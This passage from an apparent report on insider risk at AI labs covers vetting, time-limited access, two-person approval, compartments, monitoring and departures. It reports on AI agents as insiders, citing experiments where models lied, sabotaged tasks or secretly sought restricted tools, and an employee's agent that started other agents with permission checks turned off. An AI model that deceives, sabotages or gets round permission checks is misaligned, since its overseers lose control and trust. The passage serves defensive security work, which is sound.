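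Labs would also lose many researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Suspicion can drive these researchers away even if nobody rejects them. In *Caught in the crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, and 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. They were reacting largely to federal investigations and prosecutions, so the figure does not show how they would respond to careful vetting by an employer. *AI Security Priorities* concedes that overly strict measures could put off talented people.

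Origin is also a weak predictor. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 people in the earlier example come from one country, and so do all 5 hostile ones. Even in this best case for screening by origin, 995 of the 1,000 would be loyal. A foreign service that knew about the rule could also recruit someone of a different origin. Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted of acting for Saudi Arabia while working at Twitter, is an American citizen, and so were many of the people who ran laptop farms for North Korea.

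Some circumstances associated with nationality do matter. A government can threaten an employee's parents if they live within its reach, and a lab should consider that risk. But the risk depends on the particular family, so it may apply to a citizen and not to a recent immigrant. A lab can ask the same questions of everyone who will have the same access, with a lawyer's advice on the wording.

The US government clears people for classified projects, but labs largely decide for themselves how to vet staff for other work. *AI Security Priorities* cites a proposed section of the 2026 defence authorisation act that would set workforce security requirements for companies supplying AI to the Department of Defense. The government has responded to false applicants mostly with warnings and prosecutions. In May 2026 the Justice Department reported eight prison sentences in five months for Americans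 who ran laptop farms.

Labs say little in public about how they vet applicants, though their attitude seems to have changed. In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI gave The Washington Times (2024) a second-hand account of a security official at an unnamed lab who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work. The Financial Times reported the same month that Google and OpenAI were vetting staff more strictly. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring from US intelligence to counter foreign spies. Former intelligence officers know how foreign services choose and approach their targets, but at a lab they can no longer search the government's files on an applicant.

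## Limiting what any one person can see or change

Even good checks will let some hostile people through, and a loyal employee can lose control of an account. A lab therefore also needs to limit what any one account can read, change or copy. These limits apply equally to the account's owner and to a thief who has taken it over, so they work even when the lab does not know whom to distrust.

### Access to one thing, for one purpose, for a few days

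Least privilege applies to time as well as scope, so a useful permission specifies a file or system, an action and an end date. An engineer who restarts failed training jobs needs to start and stop programs, but not to read the weights or change the data.

The simplest way to limit access is by role, so that every "training engineer" gets the same permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this at ISL2. But roles tend to accumulate permissions, because when one engineer needs something new, it is easiest to add it to the role, which might also give it to 60 other engineers. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect software to check several facts each time someone tries to use a resource, such as the person's project, their location and the state of their laptop. A researcher who changes projects then loses the old access as soon as the lab updates its records.

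End dates matter because people rarely use most of their sensitive permissions. At Alder, the invented lab, 50 employees can copy the newest model's weights. If all of them have permanent access, that is 50 × 365 = 18,250 person-days of access a year. If each needs it on only ten days a year, 500 person-days would be enough, and on an average day only one or two people would have access. End dates help most against an outsider who takes over an account, because the account usually has no access to anything important. They help much less against an employee, who can wait for the next approved request.

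### One request, from approval to expiry

Suppose that Maya, a researcher at Alder, wants to know why an unreleased model became worse at arithmetic partway through training. She needs a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that the training software saved just before the drop. Her request could go like this:

1. Maya names the checkpoint, describes the experiment and asks for a copy for five days.
2. Software confirms that she works on the project, has passed the checks for this kind of access and is using an up-to-date Alder laptop.
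3. The person responsible for the model reads the request. The experiment has to run code on the checkpoint but does not need a separate copy, so they approve only the first.
4. A second approver from outside Maya's team reads the narrower request and agrees.
5. The system gives Maya a temporary credential. It works for one checkpoint, from one laptop, on an isolated group of computers that lets out at most 1 gigabyte of results a day.
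6. Maya runs her experiments, and the system records each job and the size of its results.
7. After five days the credential stops working and the system deletes her temporary files. Both approvers receive a summary of what she did. If she needs longer, she makes a new request.

If the model takes up 2 terabytes, removing all of it at 1 gigabyte a day would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. In five days, Maya could remove at most 0.25% of it. The limit does little to protect training methods, which take up far less space.

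The third step depends on an approver who understands the research well enough to see that Maya can manage without a copy. Such people are usually busy. If Alder handles 200 requests a week and each takes two approvers ten minutes, the approvers spend a total of 67 hours a week on requests, nearly two full-time jobs. Alder could let software decide the low-risk requests and keep its approvers for those that involve weights, training data or the system prompt.

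If a large training run fails at three in the morning, the engineer on call may need access before two approvers can respond. Many companies keep an emergency route for this, known as break-glass access. One person can act at once, but the system alerts others and somebody reviews the action the next day. If engineers use this route every week, the ordinary approval process is too slow.

### Managed devices and logs that show tampering

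Maya's laptop is a managed device, so Alder controls its settings. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a lab to enforce encryption, screen locks and updates on such devices, and to be able to wipe them remotely. At ISL3, they would keep personal devices out of AI research, ban USB drives with few exceptions, and restrict screenshots and copying text into unapproved programs. Blocking personal cloud accounts, of the kind Linwei Ding used at Google, also fits ISL3.

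A managed laptop is safest when it holds very little. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group preparing for SL5, said in the talk *Security* that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own machines. In Maya's case the weights stay on the servers, so someone who steals her laptop does not get them. Malicious software on the laptop could still act in her name while her credential is valid, which is a good reason to make the credential expire quickly.

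The record of what she did is useful only if nobody can quietly rewrite it. A common method relies on a hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. The log calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry and the one before:

fingerprint of entry 501 = hash(text of entry 501 + fingerprint of entry 500)

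If someone alters entry 500, its fingerprint changes and no longer fits entry 501 or any later entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the later fingerprints, so the lab should regularly send the latest one to a separate system with different administrators. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the lab write the most important records to storage that can't be overwritten.

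A tamper-evident log shows that someone has changed an entry, but the lab needs a second copy to recover the original. Someone also has to review the log. Twitter recorded Ali Alzabarah's look-ups of user accounts but still needed an outside tip to notice them.

### Two approvals for one action

A lab can enforce two-person control over its weights by encrypting them and splitting the key so that no one person can decrypt them.

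A key can be split among several people. If the secret is 7, it can be hidden in the line y = 7 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person alone cannot, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and a special kind of arithmetic, and can require three or more people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this family of methods, called threshold cryptography, for a lab's most sensitive keys from ISL3.

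The lab has to control changes to training runs and system prompts. A second person approves a particular version of the training code, the list of data or the prompt. The system stores that version's fingerprint and then loads only files whose fingerprints match. If the author edits the file after approval, even by one character, it needs a new approval. The review process that someone bypassed at xAI in May 2025 evidently lacked this check.

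The benefit can be very large. Suppose Alder divides 1,000 employees into 100 approval groups of 10, whose members can approve only each other's requests. As before, each person has a 0.1% chance of being a bad actor in a given year, whether by choice or because an attacker controls them. By the exposure formula, there is a 63% chance of at least one among the 1,000. But one is no longer enough, since a harmful request needs two bad actors in the same group. A group of 10 contains 45 possible pairs, so:

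chance of two in one group ≈ 45 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0045%

chance of two in at least one of 100 groups ≈ 100 × 0.0045% = 0.45%

Two-person control has cut the yearly chance of trouble from 63% to 0.45%, or by a factor of about 140. The size of the groups matters a great deal:

| How Alder arranges 1,000 approvers | Chance that some group holds two bad actors |
|---|---|
| 100 groups of 10 | 0.45% |
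| 20 groups of 50 | 2.3% |
| One group of 1,000 | 26% |

If anyone at a lab of 1,000 people can approve anyone else's request, a bad actor can choose among 999 colleagues, which removes much of the protection. If the approval group is very small, two people on holiday can stop the work.

The 0.45% figure assumes that bad actors appear independently. It may be too high, because two bad actors in the same group might never find out about each other. It is too low if an attacker who has recruited one engineer then looks for a second in the same group. If each such attempt has a 5% chance of success, the yearly chance of a corrupt pair rises to about 5%, over ten times the original figure. Alder could make recruiting a pair harder by choosing the approver at random from outside the requester's team, provided the approver still understands the work.

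### How a second approval fails

The calculation also assumes that the second person checks each request. Suppose approvers approve half of all requests without reading them, and each bad actor makes one harmful request a year. The chance that at least one gets through that year is 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.5)^1000, or 39%. People rubber-stamp requests when there are too many, when nearly all are harmless, or when the person asking is their boss. A lab can measure the problem by occasionally submitting requests that an approver should refuse and counting how many are approved.

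Shared credentials do more damage, because an engineer who shares a team account with a colleague, or knows where the colleague keeps a security key, can both make and approve a request. The risk then goes back to 63%, even though the log still shows two names. An administrator who can reset passwords or add approvers may be able to do the same, so those actions also need a second approval.

An honest, attentive approver can also approve the wrong thing. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange where several people had to sign each large transfer. The thieves had tampered with the web page the signers used to check the details, so it showed an ordinary transfer when the signers were handing over control of the wallet. Requiring several signatures gave no protection because all the signers relied on the same tampered page.

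A lab can reduce this risk by showing approvers the actual change on a separate device, instead of the requester's description of it. This works well for a system prompt, which a person can read in a few minutes, but even a careful reviewer can easily miss a deliberate flaw in 3,000 lines of training code. Requesters therefore need to submit large changes in small pieces, with automatic tests.

### RAND's ladder of compartments

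Two-person control applies to actions, so it can't stop an employee from remembering a training method she has already read. To protect algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on compartmentalization, which divides knowledge so that no one person or system can reach all of it.

They illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a training recipe that uses much less computing power than rivals' recipes, and Dr. Chen needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

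| Level | What separates the teams | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What someone with her account could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Nothing | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe | Every team's files |
| ISL2 | An informal habit of sharing only what people need | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
| ISL3 | Formal lists of members, which software enforces | A member of the other team writes a summary, and the system logs its transfer | The same, but unusual requests raise an alert |
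| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys | Two members approve, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, even with control of all her team's servers |
| ISL5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | Two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over by hand | The same, with no network link to the other team |

Moving from ISL1 to ISL2 gives the most protection for the effort. A stolen account then exposes one team's files instead of every team's, and the change needs no new technology. But it depends on managers' discipline, and it doesn't stop a helpful colleague from pasting the recipe into a chat.

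ISL3 formalizes this practice. Each compartment has a list of members, its own confidentiality agreement and a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. Software admits only listed members and monitors transfers between compartments, so anyone who gathers material from several leaves a record.

At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the operating system tracks copies of sensitive files. If Dr. Chen pastes part of the summary into a new document, the same restrictions apply there. The hidden mark can show that a leaked copy was hers, but it does not prove that she leaked it, because someone else may have used her account.

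At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and people who move between them may have to wait through a cooling-off period. Dr. Chen, for example, does not know who works on the recipe. A foreign intelligence service would have to recruit someone in each compartment. But a small group still has to decide how the parts fit together in one model, and that group will remain an attractive target however well the lab separates everyone else.

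### What separation costs research

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted strongly agreed that insights need fairly sophisticated compartmentalization. They also largely agreed about what belongs at ISL1 and ISL2, but they disagreed about whether security justifies measures that would slow research, limit collaboration or change a lab's culture.

Thiergart argued that the extreme separation typical of secret government programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. Her objection deserves weight because she does not oppose strong security, but she gave no figures. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give none either, though they call the ban on shared staff "particularly challenging" for AI because researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas.

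Some of the burden is easy to estimate. Suppose Alder has six compartments, which makes 15 pairs, and each pair exchanges four questions a week. If one person takes two hours to write each summary, the 60 questions take 120 hours a week, or three people working full time. At ISL5, where each question needs two researchers and a security officer, the work takes nine people, which a lab of 1,000 could spare.

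Limiting access probably does more harm when researchers don't know what to ask for. Dr. Chen can request a summary of the recipe because she knows it exists and what she wants to learn about it. If she had never heard of it, she might spend months on data that the recipe makes useless. A summary can also leave out the detail she needs, because its writer doesn't know her work. A lab cannot count the discoveries that didn't happen, which may be why the experts could agree on the facts but disagree about how much these limits harm research.

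A lab can set different levels for different parts of its work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each organisation draw the boundaries, but suggest, for example, separating current abilities from future research plans, or general techniques from those that apply to dangerous abilities. Alder could put next year's training methods and its work on biological weapons risks at ISL3 and leave the rest at ISL2. Safety researchers would need a reliable way into the closed compartments, or the lab may find problems late.

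### What the labs have published

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls. They included two-person approval for access to model weights, limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them, and a list of the only programs staff devices could run.

In a June 2024 description of its research systems, OpenAI said that staff request access through an internal service called AccessManager, which can require several approvers for sensitive resources and grant access for a limited time. OpenAI also uses one of its own models to suggest narrower roles to people who might otherwise ask for a broad one. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also begun "information tenting", a form of compartmentalization. During work on its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing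 it in a shared office.

Google has described a software system, Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks that a second person has reviewed code before it runs in the company's data centres. This form of two-person control is meant to reduce insider risk, according to Google. But the description predates the Gemini models, so it does not show how far the check covers experiments on them.

These accounts show that large companies can use the main limits, but they give much less evidence of how well the limits work. None of the three labs appears to have published how many requests its approvers refuse, how often staff use emergency access, or how many systems lie outside the rules. Those gaps matter, as Anthropic found when an employee's AI agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off.

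### Assistants that can read more than the person asking

An AI assistant that answers questions about a company's documents is easiest to set up with one account that can open everything. It can then reveal files that the person asking isn't allowed to open, as can a coding assistant that has read the whole codebase. In Dr. Chen's lab, such an assistant would undo ISL2 as soon as people started using it.

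An AI assistant that searches internal documents should use the permissions of the person asking, so that files the person isn't allowed to open never reach the model. Letting the model read everything and instructing it to keep secrets is much less reliable, because it may reveal them when a question is reworded. The same permissions have to apply to saved conversations and any search index, since both can contain pieces of the original documents.

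Search permissions do not protect secret files if the lab trained the assistant on them. The information is then in the weights, and the lab cannot block one user's access to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs at ISL2 and above to review any training on sensitive insights, and to keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the files. At ISL4 they would also ban coding assistants that send code to an outside company.

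An assistant can reveal sensitive information even when it respects every permission. Staff at Alder may all be able to see the room bookings, the guest list and the cleaning schedule, but few would bother to combine them. An assistant can do so in seconds and tell someone when the executives' room is empty. A lab should therefore check how assistants answer sensitive questions, as well as which files they can open.

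AI agents need tighter limits because they can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent working for Maya should be able to open a file only if both Maya and the agent's task have permission. Its access should end with the task, and the log should show whether Maya or the agent took each action. Agents can also make more requests than people can review. If each of Alder's 300 agents made five sensitive requests a day, and each took one person two minutes to review, the reviews would take 50 hours a day. The agents' tasks have to be narrow enough that such requests are rare.

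### Binance's own AI tool

In October 2026, attackers took over an internal AI tool at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and stole about $6.3 billion. Like an AI lab, Binance had engineers with powerful access and a system that acted on their instructions.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews with a fake company, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

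On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send instructions to the service that authorises payments. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that almost $400 million left in the first transactions, and that $1.4 billion in bitcoin left after Binance had begun to investigate. The company and its partners later froze about $2.85 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

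Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence that anyone had stolen the private keys, the secret codes that control the wallets. The thieves did not need the keys because the payment service used them on the thieves' behalf. An AI lab that guards its weights file perfectly could still have the same problem if an attacker can send commands to the system that runs the model. An hourly limit on transfers out of the wallets, enforced by a separate system, might have given Binance time to react, much as the daily limit on Maya's results would give Alder time.

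The AI tool's role is less clear than the headlines suggest. Neither Constantin nor Greig specifies what permissions it had or how the attackers used them. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who heads a security company and considers the tool the only new element of the attack. He attributes the rest to familiar weaknesses, including reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. If he is right, ordinary least privilege would have made the tool much less useful to the attackers.

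According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), Binance co-chief executive Yi He said in November that the company had loosened some access permissions during that year's push to adopt AI. It now plans to give staff only the information their jobs require. AI labs face the same temptation to loosen permissions, since an assistant is more useful when it can read everything.

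Researchers often run code from strangers. Segal recommends running it on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterward, and never on a work laptop. Greig reports that Binance's security software missed the malicious coding test, so a lab cannot rely on detection alone. Binance also lost time because it had to work out how to revoke access during the theft. A lab can rehearse revoking access and time how long it takes to cut off one engineer, one AI tool and every running agent.

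### Managing AI agents as insiders

At Binance, people misused an AI tool, but an AI agent might also misuse its access without an attacker, because it has made a mistake or is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes managing such systems as insiders. It points out that most American government rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or to personnel, and so may not cover an AI model with the same access.

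Their proposal adapts measures for human staff to AI models. Before giving a model access, an organisation would test it in the setting where it will work, including by trying to provoke misuse. It would then monitor the model continuously and block harmful actions. It would decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and how to contain a disqualified model, withdraw its access and review what happened. The memo is for the US government, but a lab could apply the same steps to its own agents.

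Pistillo and colleagues rely mostly on experiments in which models lied, sabotaged tasks or secretly tried to reach restricted tools, and they accept that models may not behave this way in real use. They go further than this evidence when they call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human insiders. A lab can run the same test on a model thousands of times and record everything it does, which it cannot do with an employee. But a model, unlike an employee, may be running in hundreds of places at once.

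That difference affects two-person control. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of having a flaw that would lead it both to request harmful actions and to approve them. If a copy of the same model reviews its requests, the copy has the same flaw, so the chance that both are flawed stays at 1%. If the reviewer is an unrelated model with the same 1% chance, and the flaws are independent, the chance falls to 0.01%. A lab that lets agents approve each other's work should use a different model as the reviewer and keep a human approver for anything that touches the weights.

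## Watching for trouble among staff, and managing departures

Even with limits on access, staff can still reach what they need for their jobs, and some may misuse it. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, notes that malicious insiders usually don't have to break any rule to gather sensitive information. Software that looks only for forbidden actions will miss them. A lab also has to notice when permitted actions form an unusual pattern, and then find out why.

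### Unusual access and blocked transfers

At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a lab to run software that learns how each account is normally used and raises an alert when that changes. If an engineer who usually opens 40 documents a week opens 600 in one evening, the software can compare this with her own history and with the activity of colleagues on the same project. The second comparison prevents many false alarms, since a whole team may open more files before a deadline. But an insider who takes two extra documents a day may never trigger an alert.

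Other tools check what leaves the network. NCC Group's *Insider Threat* (2017), a guide from a security company, describes software that stores fingerprints of sensitive files and looks for them in outgoing traffic, or flags unusually large transfers. An exact fingerprint would not have matched the PDFs that Linwei Ding made from his notes at Google. Software that compares passages of text is better at detecting material in a new format, but not a photograph of a screen or a summary in someone's own words. NCC Group also recommends a pop-up that tells people about the monitoring when they try to open a restricted area. The pop-up is inexpensive and gives an honest person a chance to stop.

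If the software at Alder flags 3% of its 1,000 employees each day, someone has to spend 10 hours reading the 30 alerts, at 20 minutes each. At 0.5%, the work would take less than two hours. Alder could reach that rate by limiting the most sensitive alerts to people near the top of its access list.

### Rooms, repeat checks and enforced holidays

Software on the network would not find a microphone like the one OpenAI's staff discovered behind a television. A sweep team searches the room by hand and uses a radio receiver to pick up transmissions. A device that only records transmits nothing, so the team also needs a detector that responds to electronic parts even when they are switched off. If Alder sweeps a room once a week, a device planted at a random time stays there for three and a half days on average. It is safer to sweep just before a sensitive meeting and keep the room locked until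 the meeting starts. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add soundproof rooms and a ban on outside devices in sensitive areas.

People's circumstances change, so a lab can repeat some of its hiring checks. According to NCC Group, people with the highest British government clearance go through full vetting every five years, and those at a lower level every ten. That is slow for an industry where someone can move from an ordinary project to the most secret one in a month. A lab would do better to have staff declare their outside interests every year and whenever their access increases.

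Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list compulsory holidays at ISL4, because a scheme that needs daily attention may come to light when a colleague takes over the work. They also list the canary trap at this level, in which a lab gives different people slightly different false details and waits to see which version leaks. Canary traps could seriously damage research, because a colleague might build an experiment on the false detail.

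### Training people to notice an approach

Someone who wants a secret from a researcher will usually seek it indirectly. They might praise the researcher's work, share a supposed secret of their own, or confidently say something wrong and wait to be corrected. At a conference, "I suppose you all still filter data the old way" may get a fuller answer than a direct question. Training helps most when staff practise such conversations and know what the lab has already made public, so they can talk freely about that and change the subject when the conversation goes further.

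Staff also need to report attempts to recruit them, and most apparently don't. In MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, researchers sent employees three messages based on ones that foreign adversaries had used, each a clearer recruitment attempt than the last. The reporting rate was no more than 39%. A stranger who spends six months befriending an employee would be harder to recognise than an email, so the rate for skilled approaches may be even lower.

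Even a 39% reporting rate is useful against a recruiter who tries several people. If five targets each decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.61^5, or about 92%. The lab can then warn the others. It should thank people who report, including those who have already told the recruiter too much, because punishing them would discourage others from reporting.

Colleagues are just as reluctant to report each other. NPSA's *Monitoring and Assessment* says that under-reporting of odd behaviour at work comes up frequently in its research, and that such behaviour has often preceded either insider activity or a welfare problem. Staff may be more willing to report a colleague if they know that doing so could get that person help.

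### One alert, from the first signal to a decision

NPSA also found organisations where one department knew about worrying behaviour and never told the others, which let some insiders carry on for longer. It recommends bringing physical, electronic and personnel information together under one accountable person. In a lab this usually means a small team from security, personnel and legal. Suppose Alder's team has to deal with Daniel, an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities:

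1. On Thursday evening, software reports that Daniel's account has opened 600 documents in two hours. Another tool has blocked an attempt to upload 12 of them to a personal account.
2. An analyst checks whether Daniel himself is using the account. His laptop, location and badge records all fit. She saves the logs and suspends his access to weights and training code, but leaves his email working.
3. The next morning she takes the case to the team. The lawyer sets the limits of the search: work systems for the past month, and no medical records or private messages.
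4. The personnel officer adds that Daniel's project is about to close, and that he complained three weeks ago about a safety test that Alder had skipped.
5. Two members of the team ask Daniel what he was doing, without accusing him of anything. He says he wanted evidence for his complaint before he lost access to the files.
6. The team checks his account against the documents he chose, writes down its decision and reasons, and sets a date for deleting the private information it collected.

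The same alert could have had several other causes:

| What the team might have found | What Alder should do |
|---|---|
| A thief was using Daniel's account | Reset his credentials, look for the intruder and tell Daniel |
| His manager had asked for a handover file | Close the case and give him an approved way to move documents |
| He wanted samples of his work for job interviews | Make sure no copies remain outside, explain the rule and give a warning |
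| He had offered the files to a rival | Remove all access, preserve the evidence and call in lawyers |
| He was documenting a skipped safety test | Preserve the documents, investigate the test and protect him from retaliation |

If Alder had seen signs of a foreign government's involvement, it should have spoken to the police before it spoke to Daniel, because Ali Alzabarah left the country soon after Twitter questioned him. Nobody criticised in Daniel's complaint should sit on the team.

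### How employees become insiders

The personnel officer's information about the closing project is relevant only if events at work help turn people into insiders. Britain's Insider Data Collection Study, which NPSA's predecessor published in 2013, looked at about 120 cases. About 76% of the insiders acted on their own initiative, and another 15% were recruited or exploited by someone else after they had joined. Only 6% had taken the job planning to abuse it. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015), a poster for employers, uses the study to show that people's loyalties can change after they are hired.

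The study covers only people who were caught, but this bias would have to be very large to reverse the result. If organisations catch half of ordinary insiders but only a tenth of planted ones, the roughly 7 planted insiders in the study would represent 70, and the other 113 would represent 226. Planted insiders would then make up 24% of the total, up from 6% but still a minority. But a lab might attract more spies than the average British employer, and one planted spy could do more harm than many ordinary thieves.

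Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, describe how the change tends to happen. Their "critical path" has four elements, which build up roughly in this order:

- a personal predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or a disorder that affects judgment;
- stress from money, family or work;
- behaviour that worries colleagues, such as arguments or security violations;
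- a poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the problem or handle it so harshly that it gets worse.

Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 78% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they contacted a foreign government, and 92% had one before they handed over information. These figures are less useful for prediction than they seem, because the study doesn't compare insiders with loyal employees. If 60% of loyal staff had also had a bad experience in the same period, having one would multiply the odds of being an insider by 0.92 / 0.60, or about 1.5. A chance of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1.5 in 1,000. Shaw and Sellers stress that very few employees show all the risk factors, and that good handling can keep even those people from becoming insiders.

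The model is better used to help people than to score them. Its warning signs include depression and heavy drinking, and in another study 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. If a lab held such problems against its staff, they would hide them, and the lab could also break disability law.

The share of insiders found to have a grievance depends heavily on which cases researchers collect. The U.S. Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University deliberately chose cases of sabotage, examining 49 attacks from 1996 to 2002, and found that a negative event at work had triggered most of them. Schneier (2005), in *Insider Threats*, objected that revenge is naturally the main motive for destroying things, and that the study left out embezzlement and other crimes that benefit the attacker. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment,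 and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers a much broader set of cases and supports his objection. Only 51 of its roughly 1,100 insiders, or 4.6%, showed signs of disgruntlement, while outsiders had recruited or induced 14%. The 4.6% is probably too low, since a court file on a theft may not mention how the thief felt about the employer.

In *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, Whitty (2018) also found several routes. She studied 99 British cases by interviewing investigators, managers and colleagues who had known the insider. Besides the disgruntled employee, she describes types such as the show-off, the addict and the career criminal. Her interviewees already knew how each case ended, which may have made earlier behaviour look more suspicious than it did at the time.

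### Lessons from nuclear sites

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a 2014 study by Bunn and Sagan, reports that insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, even though nuclear sites have guards, fences and vetted staff. Insiders may account for a smaller share of thefts from AI labs, because outsiders can steal data remotely, while nuclear material has to be physically taken from a site that is very hard for them to enter.

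Bunn and Sagan's more useful lessons concern the mistakes organisations make. Managers assume that serious insider threats exist only in other organisations, that background checks have solved the problem, or that somebody will act on an obvious warning sign. Bunn and Sagan chose their cases for what they could teach, so the cases cannot show how common each mistake is. They also note that the nuclear industry routinely shares lessons from accidents but has no comparable practice for security incidents. AI labs have no such practice either, and many of their incidents become public only through a court case.

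Bunn and Sagan also describe an insider who detonated explosives on a reactor's pressure vessel. They think many such attacks were meant to send a message to management. An employee who has an easier way to get management's attention has less reason to mount such an attack.

### Handling grievances before they grow

Research outside security suggests that how an employer treats people affects how much they steal. In a 1990 study, the psychologist Jerald Greenberg compared factories whose owner had temporarily cut pay by 15%. Managers at one factory explained the cut fully and with obvious regret, while those at another announced it briefly and coldly. Theft rose at both, but much more at the second. These were small thefts by factory workers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to researchers with trade secrets. The study still supports the idea that explaining bad news can help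 even when the news itself stays the same.

NPSA lists ineffective grievance processes and poor management among the factors that raise the risk of an insider act. A lab could let staff take complaints to someone outside their management chain, promise an answer by a fixed date, and explain any refusal. It could also offer confidential help with debt, addiction or threats against relatives. An employee who is being blackmailed is unlikely to use this service if the security team reads its files.

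Grievance handling will not stop a greedy thief or a trained spy, but it costs little and also benefits the vast majority of employees, who pose no threat.

### When somebody leaves

Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the acts of sabotage in one study of critical infrastructure. In PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005), Dawn Cappelli, who has worked on such studies, said that some organisations don't disable former employees' access at all, while others miss a single gap that the former employee then finds.

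Companies often overlook the colleagues' passwords that a departing employee may know. Three weeks after being laid off, one man got back into his former employer's network with a co-worker's username and password. He defaced the company's website and emailed customers their own passwords. The first investigation failed to identify him, and about six weeks later he broke in again and reset every password on the network.

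When an employee leaves, a lab should therefore:

- close the person's accounts and end any sessions that are still open;
- change every password and access key they shared with others;
- stop AI agents and scheduled programs that run in their name, or give them a new owner;
- collect laptops, phones, security keys and badges;
- remove them from chat groups and shared calendars, including those on outside services;
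- remind them in writing what they must keep secret and whom to call if someone approaches them.

When to end a departing employee's access depends on how they leave. If they are dismissed, access should end during the dismissal conversation. Someone who resigns may work a notice period, and NCC Group advises weighing the risk of continued access against what the person still needs. Most people could finish a handover without access to model weights or future research plans.

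Employees choose when to resign, so they can copy files first, as xAI alleges Xuechen Li did. A lab can review the previous 60 or 90 days of file transfers as soon as someone with sensitive access gives notice, because the files may already be at a rival by that person's last day.

A lab can cut off someone's access abruptly and still treat them with courtesy. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's systems several years later. He blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him. That may be an excuse, but a lab loses nothing by letting someone collect their things in private and say goodbye.

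### Knowledge that leaves with them

A departure checklist cannot remove what people remember. If 15% of Alder's 1,000 employees leave each year and a training method stays useful for two years, about 300 former employees may know something a rival could still use. Alder cannot watch them and would have no right to. Compartmentalization helps because it limits what each of them learned while working there.

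Former employees also still have friends at the lab. ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, describes a retired research scientist who recruited former colleagues, still in their jobs, to steal trade secrets for sale overseas. Staff need to know that a trusted former teammate has no more right to an internal document than a stranger.

A confidentiality agreement can forbid a former employee from revealing a lab's secret training recipe, and trade secret law does so even without one. Neither can stop people from using the general skills of their profession, and the boundary between those skills and a lab's secrets is often unclear. For example, an engineer who spent a year learning that an approach fails will not try it at her next job, whether or not she tells anyone why.

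A non-compete agreement avoids that difficulty by keeping the person away from rivals, but California enforces almost none of them. Its courts also won't bar someone from a job on the grounds that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there. In Britain, courts may uphold a non-compete if it is no wider than necessary, and Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some staff there to stay out of the industry for up to a year. A year is long enough for many insights to lose their value, but a non-compete also holds back people who have done nothing wrong, and it may make the lab a less attractive place to work.

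### Secrecy and the right to warn

An agreement that protects training recipes can also stop people from saying they think a lab is dangerous. In its exit papers, OpenAI once threatened to take back shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. After Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms. Banning criticism does nothing for security, because an opinion that the company is reckless is not a trade secret.

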